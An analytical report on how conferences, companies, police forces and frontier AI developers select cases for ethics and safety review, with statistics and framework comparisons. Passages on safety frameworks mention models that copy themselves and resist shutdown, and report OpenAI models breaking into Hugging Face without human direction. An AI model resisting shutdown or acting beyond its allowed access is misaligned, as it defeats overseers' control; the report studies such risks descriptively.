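| Responsible research practice | 30 (8.3%) | 61 (15.4%) |
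| Legal compliance | 17 (4.7%) | 39 (9.9%) |
| Breach of the Code of Ethics | not on the form | 53 (13.4%) |
| "I don't know" | 38 (10.5%) | not on the form |
| No area given | 80 (22.1%) | not allowed |

Fairness comes to 30.9% rather than the published 33.7%, which is still more than double its 2022 share. But the form had also changed. In 2022 reviewers left the area blank on 80 papers and ticked "I don't know" on 38. In 2023 they had to name at least one area, so nearly every area's share was bound to grow. One way around this is to count ticks instead of papers. Fairness received 47 of the 295 ticks for a named area in 2022, or 16%, and 122 of 588 in 2023, or 21%. Reviewers seem to have become more concerned about fairness relative to other harms, but by much less than a factor of three.

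Published totals for 2022 disagree. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, counted 419 flagged papers in the main track and 81 in the datasets track, 500 in all. A year later, the conference published a table, marked preliminary, that gave the 2022 figures as 362 and 112, or 474 in all. Neither account explains the difference.

Luccioni and colleagues found that 103 of the 115 main-track papers whose flag named no area had no apparent ethical issue, but someone had to read all 115 to establish this. The requirement to name an area may have discouraged such flags, which could help explain why the share of main-track papers with a flag fell from 3.48% to 3.20%.

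The flag rate changed more in the datasets track, where reviewers flagged 25% of papers in 2022 and 11% in 2023, while submissions more than doubled. The 2023 chairs were encouraged and thought researchers were taking ethics more seriously. They may have been right, but less vigilant reviewers would have produced the same figures. Of the 81 flagged papers in the track that Luccioni and colleagues counted, 31 had confirmed issues, and in four cases the ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditional acceptance.

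Flagging then rose again. NeurIPS (2024) reported that 958 of 17,491 submissions (5.5%) were flagged and that it had 377 ethics reviewers. If two of them reviewed each flagged paper, as in 2021, each would handle about five papers. Submissions grew to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). At the 2024 rate, nearly 1,200 of those would be flagged, over four times as many as in 2021.

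### How other conferences try to cut false flags

ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing system for conferences on language technology, has tried to make each flag more informative. Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024) complained in *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* that a huge majority of flags had no reason or only something like "N/A". The system requires a written justification, and ethics chairs make an initial assessment before assigning a full review.

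The guidelines also list poor reasons to flag a paper, including a missing ethics section and a copyright or consent problem that the reviewer has identified and could raise with the authors. Reviewers shouldn't flag a paper just because it uses human annotators, deals with medicine or law, or contains data on a sensitive subject. For example, a hate-speech dataset may need ethics review if annotators had to read traumatic material, but the reviewer should explain that concern rather than just cite the topic.

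ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* also give the experts a test. A "substantial ethical issue" is one that creates an increased risk of harm outside the field's current norms, and the expert should tie it to the association's code and suggest a remedy. One of the guidelines' bad examples is a complaint that annotators earned less than the British minimum wage, even though the study might have taken place anywhere. The test protects authors from such complaints and from reviewers who want to hold one paper responsible for a whole discipline.

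The test also means that a paper using a harmful practice creates no risk outside the norm if everyone in its field does the same. The guidelines accept that norms evolve, but a reviewer who sticks closely to this test will not do much to change them. Some NeurIPS ethics reviewers have reasoned similarly. Liu and colleagues found that about 15% of the public reviews treated an issue as part of a larger problem in the subfield, sometimes as a reason not to reject the paper. One expert accepted that people could misuse an image generator but saw nothing unique to that paper. This reasoning is fair to the authors, but it could let a dangerous line of work continue one paper at a time, with no author responsible for the overall result.

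At FAccT (2026), a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, reviewers flag a paper by ticking a box and can add a comment. The program chairs may add reviewers with relevant expertise only after confirming that there is a real concern. The conference's broad list of possible concerns includes warfare, dangerous materials, discrimination and fair pay for annotators.

It is hard to know how well this works because Alikhani and Prabhakaran gave no counts from before or after the guidelines. A stricter threshold could reduce false flags but let more real problems through. Planning is also difficult, and in ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), the ethics chairs called the volume of reviews a major issue because they could not predict it. They asked for statistics from several conference cycles.

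### What authors say about harm, and what experts ask them to add

Authors can describe possible harms before reviewers do. NeurIPS required a broader impact statement in 2020, then made it optional in 2021 and added a checklist. Liu and colleagues found statements in 768 of the papers accepted in 2021, about a third, and analysed a random sample of 231. Authors discussed malicious users in 14% of the sample and argued that theoretical work has no societal impact in 8%. They proposed a way to reduce a harm in only 11%, and had put one into practice in five papers (2%).

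The same few dangers recurred in the statements, and they differed enormously in severity. They included fake videos, surveillance and biochemical weapons, and one paper discussed trained agents whose behaviour might not match human values. A few researchers therefore raised catastrophic dangers, though no rule required it. Most statements didn't try to weigh the dangers against the benefits. Under the current NeurIPS rules, a separate section is still optional, but authors should consider possible harms and may discuss them anywhere within the page limit.

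Ethics reviewers in 2021 also asked mainly for more discussion. About half of the public reviews recommended identifying or discussing an issue, and 27% recommended steps to reduce the harm, which sometimes meant only a fuller discussion of possible safeguards. Two-thirds asked for additions to the paper, while 6% asked for removals. Some of those removals were substantial. One team agreed to replace an image dataset that its creators had withdrawn, and said it had used the dataset because an earlier paper had.

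Authors replied to 56 of the 96 public ethics reviews, and in every reply they accepted at least some of the advice. But almost all the public reviews were of accepted papers, and the reviews of 215 rejected papers stayed private. Bengio and colleagues, who could see the whole set, found that authors replied to only 31% of ethics reviews. The public exchanges therefore probably make authors look more cooperative than they were.

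### What happens to a flagged paper after rejection

Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* by studying ICLR, another major machine-learning conference, which publishes all submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers. Flagged submissions at ICLR rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Some of the increase probably reflects the growth in submissions at most AI conferences.

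The researchers wanted to know whether authors acted on a concern once the reviewers who had raised it no longer had any say. They searched a large index of publications for later versions of 1,857 flagged ICLR submissions that had been rejected or withdrawn. Because titles and author lists often change, they checked the likely matches by hand and kept 446. For each, they found the concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions.

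| Change related to the flagged concern | Later versions (of 446) |
|---|---|
| None that the researchers could observe | 217 (49%) |
| Mainly wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 (34%) |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 (17%) |

In 76 papers (17%), the authors had changed the research itself, for example by removing identifying details, obtaining consent or IRB approval, adding safety tests or restricting access to their data. In the other 83%, they had left the research unchanged, at least on the point in question. Nishi and colleagues read 25 complete review histories and found that authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version.

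The study may miss the strongest effects of ethics review, because a project that researchers abandoned because of a flag could not appear among the 446. It also leaves out accepted papers, on which a conference can still impose conditions. The study did not compare flagged papers with unflagged ones, and some of the 76 teams may have changed their methods for reasons unrelated to the flag.

If ICLR reviewers flag as erratically as NeurIPS reviewers did in 2021, many of the 217 papers may have had no real problem to fix. Nishi and colleagues counted changes after each flag but did not have experts judge whether the flag was justified. The 83% figure is therefore good evidence that a flag rarely changes the research, but weaker evidence that authors ignore valid criticism.

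Only three of the 25 invited researchers took part in the interviews. One described revisions that only added another table and more metrics. Another had rewritten the introduction and abstract, and compared review to a coin flip. The third called peer review "really about an editorial process", even though this team had cut part of the paper and recruited 5,000 participants for another round of annotation. This suggests that authors don't always distinguish research from presentation in the same way as the researchers who studied them.

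Nishi and colleagues propose that authors confidentially tell the next conference they submit to about any earlier ethics flag, and explain whether they changed the research or dispute the concern. An independent ethics reviewer could then assess the concern without the conference's ordinary reviewers and area chairs seeing the old review. Authors would find it harder to escape a valid objection by resubmitting to different reviewers, but they would also have to respond again to mistaken flags. The extra work might therefore bring little benefit unless conferences first get better at flagging the right papers.

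They also propose an ethics submission before the full paper, while authors can still change how they collect data. Stanford's panel already reviews projects before researchers receive their grants, but it covers only one university. A conference would have to find reviewers for thousands of plans, including many that would never become finished papers.

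## How companies and police forces choose cases for ethics review

Unlike a conference, a company can review a product before selling it and can turn a customer away. But the company also employs most of the reviewers, and it loses the sale if they say no. Microsoft has described in some detail how it handles this through its Sensitive Uses review, which it started in 2017.

### What sends a Microsoft project to review

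According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), a project needs this review if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- have a consequential effect on a person's legal status or life opportunities
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict or undermine somebody's human rights

Microsoft's examples of sensitive uses are a system that decides who gets healthcare first, a safety alarm for factory workers, and cameras in public places that could restrict people's right to assemble. In its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a filing under an international reporting scheme, the company separates sensitive uses from "restricted" uses, on which it has already imposed specific limits, and "unsupported" uses, which nobody designed or tested the system for.

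The three triggers mostly describe harm to individuals, so they fit present social harms well. A model that helped someone make a weapon could also cause physical injury, but Microsoft handles dangers on that scale mainly through a separate framework based on capability thresholds. It also has a separate policy on chatbots and emotional entanglement, a concern closer to personal autonomy.

In practice, Microsoft reviews a broader range of cases than the three triggers suggest. It reviewed Copilot Cowork, an assistant that can send emails and arrange meetings, because of its "agentic capabilities", meaning that it can carry out tasks rather than just answer questions. Such capabilities aren't listed in any of the triggers. The reviewers presumably thought that a system acting on someone's behalf could cause one of the listed harms, but Microsoft doesn't explain which. More than 30% of Sensitive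 Uses cases in the year to June 2026 involved agents or similar products.

At Microsoft, an employee's report goes to a local "Responsible AI Champ", a colleague who knows the rules and liaises with the central team. The Champ and the company's Office of Responsible AI gather the facts and check whether an earlier decision covers the case. Reviewers deliberate when they have no precedent to follow (Microsoft, 2021). Relying on precedent saves time, but if reviewers overlook a harm in their first decision on a new type of product, they may overlook it again each time they follow that decision.

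The most serious cases also go to Microsoft's Sensitive Uses Panel, whose members come from the company's own research, policy and engineering organizations. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* lists engineers, lawyers, social scientists and security specialists among the central team, and says that the panel adds expertise in subjects such as human rights and privacy.

### A police request for face recognition

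*Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, Microsoft's training page for other organizations, describes the best-documented case. A law enforcement agency wanted face recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and identify prisoners moving around inside. An employee reported the request, and the local Champ and the Office of Responsible AI sent all three proposals to a working group of Aether, Microsoft's expert advisory committee.

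The working group judged each use separately. It decided that Microsoft should not support the traffic stops because neither the technology nor the arrangements around it were mature enough to deal with the harm from mistakes. It allowed a trial system for the prison uses, provided that people kept control, the customer trained its staff, and the two organizations exchanged feedback. The customer also had to come back to Microsoft before using the system for anything else. At the time, Microsoft's senior leaders had the final say on novel, high-impact cases.

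This appears to be the request that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described in April 2019. In his account, reported by Claims Journal (2019), a Californian agency wanted to check the face of everyone its officers pulled over against a database of suspects. Smith said Microsoft refused over human rights concerns. The company had concluded that the software, trained mostly on pictures of white men, would lead police to hold innocent women and minorities more often. Accounts of the ending differ slightly: in 2021 Microsoft said it had turned the deal down, but according to the training page, the company explained the problems and the customer decided not to pursue that use.

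Microsoft called the roadside system "premature", which leaves open what would happen if the software became accurate. Better accuracy would reduce wrongful stops, but it would also give police a reliable way to check the identity of anyone who drove past. Microsoft did say that society needed to discuss the technology and pass laws on it first, so it wasn't treating the matter as purely technical. It gave a weaker explanation for approving the prison trial, describing training for prison staff but not mentioning any consultation with prisoners, who have much less chance than drivers of avoiding the cameras.

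Most of Microsoft's published cases ended with conditions rather than a refusal. After reviewing Custom Neural Voice, which creates synthetic voices that could be used to impersonate people, the company restricted which customers could have it, published acceptable uses, and added technical checks to make sure the speaker took an active part in creating the voice (Microsoft, 2022). For Smart Impression, which drafts the summary of a radiology report, the reviewers' requirements led the product team to leave the feature off by default and require a radiologist to approve each draft before it enters a patient's record.

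### What the number of reviews can tell us

From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft supported more than 450 Sensitive Uses reviews and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. That is nearly two Sensitive Uses reviews and ten generative AI reviews per working day, assuming about 250 working days a year. A product like Copilot Cowork could appear in both totals, so adding them could count some products twice.

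The 450 is not directly comparable with the figure of 300 that Microsoft published in 2024, because the 300 were submissions received in calendar year 2023, while the 450 were reviews in a year that ended in June. Microsoft did not give a yearly total in its account of the 2024 reviews. The share of cases that involved generative AI is easier to compare, at nearly 70% in 2023 and 77% in 2024. A company building more generative AI would expect such a rise even if its reviewers' priorities stayed the same.

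These figures don't measure how much harm the reviews prevented. Microsoft's 2026 account of the process doesn't include the number of projects that reviewers refused, changed or left alone. Even a count of refusals would be hard to interpret, because product teams may drop an idea when they expect reviewers to object. Submissions could rise because products became riskier, employees became more careful, or sales grew. Nearly 30% of the cases in the latest year were systems built for particular customers.

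A before-and-after test is better evidence than a count of meetings or forms because it measures the product itself. Microsoft commissioned one for its image generator, Designer, outside the Sensitive Uses process. NewsGuard, an organization whose journalists rate news sources, tried to make the software illustrate false stories about politics, and 12% of the 275 images had problematic content. Microsoft improved its filters, retried the prompts that had produced those images, and reported a figure of 3.6%. The engineers already knew which prompts had failed, so the filters might do worse on new ones.

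### Software that decides which products people review

Microsoft has automated some of the sorting of generative AI reviews. Ten a day would be a lot for a small group of experts. Employees answer a few factual questions, and software directs them to the requirements for that level of risk. The company added quality checks to make sure the requirements suit the product. If those checks fail, an employee who misunderstands a question or wants to launch quickly could still get less demanding requirements for a risky feature.

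Meta planned to have software perform up to 90% of the risk assessments that changes to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp go through before release, according to internal documents NPR reported on in May 2025. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision, with a list of risks and the requirements to meet before launch. NPR also reported that Meta was considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content.

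Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complicated issues. It also said it audited the automated decisions that nobody had reviewed. A former executive told NPR that launching products faster and with less scrutiny would raise the risks. In October 2025, news outlets reported that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organization and had told staff in an internal memo that automation had reduced the need for some roles.

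Both accounts could be accurate. At a company that constantly changes its apps, nine changes in ten may well be trivial, such as moving a button. The disagreement is about who identifies the change that isn't trivial. The product team that wants to launch supplies the answers, and that team might see a new way for teenagers to share their location as a small change to a map. The most useful figure would be how often Meta's auditors disagree with a decision the software made alone.

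### How a board's design affects its agenda

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out five choices a company has to make about its board: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and its resources. The first most obviously affects which cases the board reviews, but the others do too. For example, a board with a broad mandate but only two hours a month won't be able to review most of what falls within that mandate.

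Some evidence on how real boards make these choices comes from *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024). The researchers contacted 35 people and interviewed 17 who worked with AI or data in companies, universities, governments and nonprofits. The interviews took place between July and September 2023 and lasted half an hour to an hour each. The researchers chose technical staff over managers because they wanted people with practical experience of these systems. Eight of the 17 described a board that reviewed algorithms.

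| Board's sector | What it reviews | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Cases chosen by risk | No power to decide |
| Technology | Documentation | No power to decide |
| Health | Everything | Majority vote |
| Health | Documentation | Unanimous vote |
| Health | Everything | Co-chairs decide |
| Health | Projects whose developers ask for review | No power to decide |
| Finance (two boards) | Everything, in more or less depth according to risk | Consensus |

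The health board that waited for developers to ask for a review let them decide which cases it saw. Bernstein and colleagues saw the same weakness in voluntary reviews. The two finance boards reviewed every model, but in varying depth. They could still misjudge a risk, but teams could not avoid review by staying silent.

Membership also affected the agenda. One health board always included a regulatory expert, a biostatistician and an operational leader, and brought in others, such as a specialist in health equity, when it needed them. This makes sense if specialists are scarce, but the regular members will think of calling the equity specialist only after they notice that a model might treat some patients unfairly, and noticing this is part of that specialist's job.

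Five of the eight boards in the study could stop a project. If approval must be unanimous, one worried member can block a project, whereas a majority can overrule that person. All eight boards were internal committees, though the government board also included people from industry and nonprofits. Outsiders can be more independent, but they rely on the organization to tell them what it is building. Employees know more about the products but may find it harder to oppose a manager who decides their promotions.

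Five of the boards relied on volunteers. Two interviewees said that more colleagues had volunteered than the board needed, while another struggled to get work on time from members whose main jobs came first. Review times varied widely. One financial company could approve a low-risk model almost instantly but took two weeks to a month to approve a complicated one. An interviewee in health described a process with several checkpoints that took over a year.

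Money was the most common difficulty, and 13 of the 17 people mentioned a conflict between responsible AI and profit. Several thought review bodies and jobs were vulnerable in an economic downturn. One said the staff concerned were often among the first fired because they did badly on measures designed for programmers. A reviewer who knows this has a reason to pick cases that produce visible results.

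Nobody gave Hadley and colleagues a clear threshold for success. Some boards counted their reviews and approvals, and one in finance treated a lack of public failures as success. This is a weak measure because a board that did nothing could have the same record for years. The researchers concluded from practitioners' accounts that review boards were among the more effective approaches, but they did not observe meetings or compare reviewed products with unreviewed ones. They also found participants through their contacts and at professional conferences, including one on fairness, so their sample can't be used to estimate how many organizations have such boards.

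### Google's council and Axon's armed drones

Google's outside council of 2019, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, ended before it could discuss a case. Google had planned four meetings that year for the eight members to discuss difficult questions under its AI principles, such as face recognition and fairness. The company chose the members and did not have to follow their advice.

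Over 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against Kay Coles James, a member of Google's council and president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Critics also objected to Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher appointed to the council, declined to serve. When Google closed the council, it said the group "can't function as we wanted" in the current environment and promised to find other ways to get outside opinions. James later wrote in *The Washington Post* that she had wanted to help and had been met with hostility.

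Google controlled the formal agenda and its employees had no say in who would sit on the council, but their objections made membership the only question anyone discussed. They had a serious point, since members who opposed legal protections for transgender people might have given less weight to the harms AI could do to that group. Google's defenders could answer that a council whose members agreed with each other would be of little use. Either way, the council would have met four times a year without the power to block a product, so it might not have changed much.

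Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, involved its outside ethics board in product decisions. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers, which police would have used only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun.

A few weeks later, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon then announced it was developing Taser drones for schools, along with a network of surveillance cameras. The board had not reviewed this proposal, and its members publicly criticized it. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, paused the project, but nine members resigned anyway. They said the drones had no realistic chance of solving mass shootings and that the company had gone ahead in a way that seemed to exploit the tragedy.

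Smith replied that an armed drone in schools was an idea rather than a product, and that he had wanted to start a public discussion. He thought it unfortunate that the members had left before he could address their technical questions. But because Axon had announced the idea first, the board could no longer shape it in private. The earlier vote was about a police trial, so Axon could say the board had never voted on schools, even though the new proposal was much broader than the one the majority had rejected.

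The board's influence came partly from the publicity its members could create, and they could resign only once. The effect of its advice on body cameras wasn't permanent either. In December 2025, the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon cameras with face recognition. Smith described the trial as early field research rather than a product launch.

### A police ethics committee that publishes its minutes

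Outsiders know about the disagreement at Axon mainly because people resigned. West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham and the surrounding area, has a data ethics committee whose papers and minutes provide a more regular public record. The force and the elected commissioner who oversees it set up the committee in 2019. Its independent members advise on data projects but cannot block them.

That April, *The Guardian* used the minutes to report the committee's concerns about a model for identifying offenders who might go on to commit more harmful crimes. Members had unanswered questions, including about possible discrimination, and wanted more information before supporting the model. The newspaper could report these doubts while the project was still under discussion, which would have been very difficult with a confidential company review.

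The committee was stricter about a tool called Most Serious Violence, part of a national project led by West Midlands Police and funded by the Home Office. The tool was meant to predict who would commit their first serious offence with a gun or knife within the next two years. *Wired* reported in August 2020 that the tool's developers had claimed an accuracy of up to 75%, then found a coding error in the training data and saw accuracy fall below 20% once they corrected it. The committee unanimously refused to support further work on the tool at that accuracy, and development of that version stopped. Police had never used it in operations.

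The committee does not deserve all the credit, because the developers had found the error themselves. Its members also had other worries about the project, but it is impossible to know whether they would have opposed a tool that really was 75% accurate, or whether the force would have heeded their objections. Outsiders can at least see from the published papers what the developers claimed and how the committee responded.

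## How AI developers' safety committees select catastrophic risks

The developers of the largest AI models mostly publish rules that set out which dangers their safety committees look for and what should happen when they find one. West Midlands Police, by contrast, publishes its ethics committee's views on particular projects. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organization that tests AI models, found that the developers' policies share plans for testing and oversight, and commitments to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards are ready.

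### How a danger leads to a release decision

OpenAI describes its procedure in detail. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025 and appears to have still been the latest in early December 2026, although the company promised in August to revise it. For biological and chemical weapons, the procedure works like this:

1. OpenAI writes a threat model, an account of how an AI model could lead to severe harm, and the Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves it.
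2. The company sets two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help to make a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could do the whole job itself with the right equipment.
3. Staff run automated tests before release and compare the results with warning scores they chose in advance. They use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, because they want to know how much help a determined attacker could get.
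4. The advisory group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the evidence is unclear, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts.
5. The group then considers a report on the safeguards. It can recommend releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or changing the conditions of release.
6. OpenAI's chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, makes the decision.

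A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. The group should keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible, and the company's leaders can act without it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the leaders' decisions and require reports from them, and the board can reverse a decision. The advisory group therefore can't stop a release, even though its members study the evidence most closely. The directors can stop one, but they depend heavily on management for information.

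The procedure also requires enough staff to design and run the tests. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists.

### OpenAI's five tests for a risk category

OpenAI closely follows only a few "tracked" categories of capability. When it announced the current version, in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said it wanted a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. Under OpenAI's framework, a capability belongs on the list if it creates a risk that passes five tests:

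1. **Plausible.** It must be "possible to identify a causal pathway for a severe harm" that frontier AI makes possible. Somebody has to be able to describe the route from the model to the disaster, but OpenAI sets no minimum probability.
2. **Measurable.** OpenAI must be able to create or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
3. **Severe.** There must be a plausible threat model that "would create severe harm". OpenAI sets the bar at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
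4. **Net new.** People could not already bring about the outcome "with existing tools and resources", such as those of 2021. An outcome also counts as new if AI makes it possible on a larger scale, at a lower cost or for a different kind of attacker.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** The harm must be "immediately felt", or else "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate".

The risk that a model helps a novice make a known biological weapon passes all five tests. Experts can describe how an attack would happen, and OpenAI measures how much a model helps at each of five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent. An attack could kill thousands of people, which would be irreversible. The fourth test, whether the risk is new, is less clear-cut because trained specialists could make such weapons before these models existed, but the risk passes because the model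 would let novices make them too.

Suppose a bank's AI system wrongly turns down mortgage applications from Black families. The harm is easy to explain, but it is much harder to meet OpenAI's definition of severe. If 100,000 families each lost $20,000, the total would be $2 billion, or 1% of $200 billion. Lenders discriminated long before 2021, so the harm isn't net new unless AI greatly increases its scale. The bank could reopen the applications and pay compensation, although some families would still have lost the house they wanted.

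The second test gives an odd result, since discrimination is the easier of these two harms to measure. But OpenAI's tests measure what a model is able to do, and discrimination is usually a fault in how a system does its job, which a more capable model might commit less often. Mortgage discrimination would therefore fit the framework poorly even if OpenAI lowered its threshold for severity.

OpenAI says that its wider safety work covers many less severe harms, and that it set a high threshold here so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. This triage is reasonable for a committee that has to understand both pathogens and computer security. But it makes it difficult for many moderate harms to qualify as a category, because OpenAI asks whether a capability could cause a disaster, and slow, widespread losses seldom look like disasters.

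### Catastrophic risks that also fail the tests

The tests also exclude some catastrophic risks. OpenAI's first framework had a single category for "model autonomy", meaning loss of control. Version 2 split this category up. AI self-improvement became a tracked category, alongside biological and chemical weapons and cybersecurity. Two other parts became "research categories", which OpenAI studies without setting High and Critical thresholds. One is long-range autonomy, a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. The other is a model's ability to survive, copy itself and resist shutdown.

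OpenAI said the threat models for these two were not yet mature enough. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the research list, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. So a danger can be left off the tracked list because experts don't know how to test for it, even if it could be worse than some dangers on the list.

Fifteen months after that decision, OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face without a person directing each step, which looks a lot like long-range autonomy. The framework made some provision for this. If a model reaches High in a tracked category, OpenAI should also prepare a report on what would happen if the model itself misbehaved. The committee therefore considers loss of control mainly when a model is already rated High for hacking, weapons or self-improvement.

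OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement shows how hard it is to write a useful one. A model counts as Critical if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI could confirm this only after months of acceleration, so its framework also includes an earlier sign, an AI agent that does research better than any human. The company would still have to decide what counts as such an agent.

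### Why persuasion left OpenAI's list

OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its framework and removed it in the second. It said that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria, which are based on a specific definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It did not say which of the five criteria persuasion failed to meet.

The company said it would handle persuasion in other ways:

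- through its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave
- by banning the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying
- by investigating misuse, including influence operations

It also said it would continue to study how persuasive its models were and how they affected people's emotional well-being. However, a ban on political campaigning doesn't require anyone to measure how persuasive a new model is before release, and investigators usually can't examine an influence operation until it has started.

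In his blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz called OpenAI's reasoning "entirely unpersuasive." He accepted that society and other teams at OpenAI should deal with moderate persuasion risks. But the old Critical level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests, and he did not think society could cope with such a model even if warned. He thought the purpose of a preparedness framework was to track risks long before they became problems.

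Mowshowitz has the better argument about the extreme case, because a model with that much influence could plausibly lead to thousands of deaths, which the definition of severe harm doesn't seem to exclude. OpenAI's argument makes more sense for ordinary political advertising, where one company's release decision can't solve the whole problem. But OpenAI could have made persuasion a research category, since it created those categories for capabilities that might contribute to severe harm but did not yet meet the tests.

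OpenAI again covers harmful manipulation, in a separate document called the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. But the company still treats the *Preparedness Framework* as its main approach to the most serious risks, and it acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI recommends handling manipulation through safeguards across the system and continued monitoring, rather than relying only on checks before release.

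OpenAI also revised the Model Spec in October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that "human agency" is now one of the document's five central values, and that models should help users make their own decisions. This value concerns personal autonomy rather than loss of control over AI. The company admitted that its current models did not yet fully follow the revised document.

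### Google DeepMind and Anthropic take different approaches

Google DeepMind added manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the change as part of a third version of the framework, which covers a wider set of risks. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* quotes the new threshold, which applies to models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours in identified high stakes contexts".

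Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold covers what a model could do for somebody who wants to manipulate others, so it fits an election campaign more easily than a lonely user who comes to depend on a chatbot. It also lets the company decide which contexts have high enough stakes. Still, Google DeepMind has committed to looking for this capability, while OpenAI's main framework has no such threshold.

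The table gives what appear to be the latest versions of the three frameworks in late 2026.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 | 3.4, July 2026 |
| Risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Misuse, including harmful manipulation; misalignment and AI research as one combined area | Catastrophic risks, which the company assesses in risk reports |
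| Outside scrutiny | Independent testing when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and testers are available | Outside parties involved "where required or appropriate" | Outside reviewers for risk reports, with rules on their selection and access |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) aims to identify the capability levels at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. *Frontier safety* says the company uses it alongside Google's broader AI principles. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged the latest version an improvement, particularly for its stricter security against insiders and well-resourced attackers. But it called the new governance section thin and said the framework still relied on the company's own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. The council that can recommend against a model is also internal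 to the company.

Anthropic rewrote its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, saying it wanted its decisions to be more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). The policy now centres on a safety roadmap and risk reports, some of which outside reviewers examine. Under the October 2024 version, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the company had met its safety requirements. Semafor reported that the rewrite dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and that Anthropic would no longer pause when it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

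OpenAI may also reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions guard against developers simply matching each other's weaker safeguards, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them, even though it has a competitive interest in the reduction.

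The three policies also change at very different speeds. Anthropic went from version 3.0 to 3.4 in less than five months, while OpenAI's second version was still current, as far as the public could tell, after more than nineteen months. Frequent revisions make it harder for outsiders to hold a developer to its rules, but slow revision meant that OpenAI had to apply a 2025 document to a 2026 model that turned out to be very good at hacking.

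### How OpenAI judged Astra

OpenAI first treated one of its models as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. Six months later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI confirmed that designation on 1 September and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

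A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal.

Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers during training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In separate assessments led by experts, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

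OpenAI itself decided to treat the model as Critical. The framework requires success against "many" systems, and the company's public account describes a browser and an operating system in detail, so an outsider could reasonably ask whether that is enough. OpenAI said it based the decision on its whole investigation. Given what it had found, this was the cautious choice.

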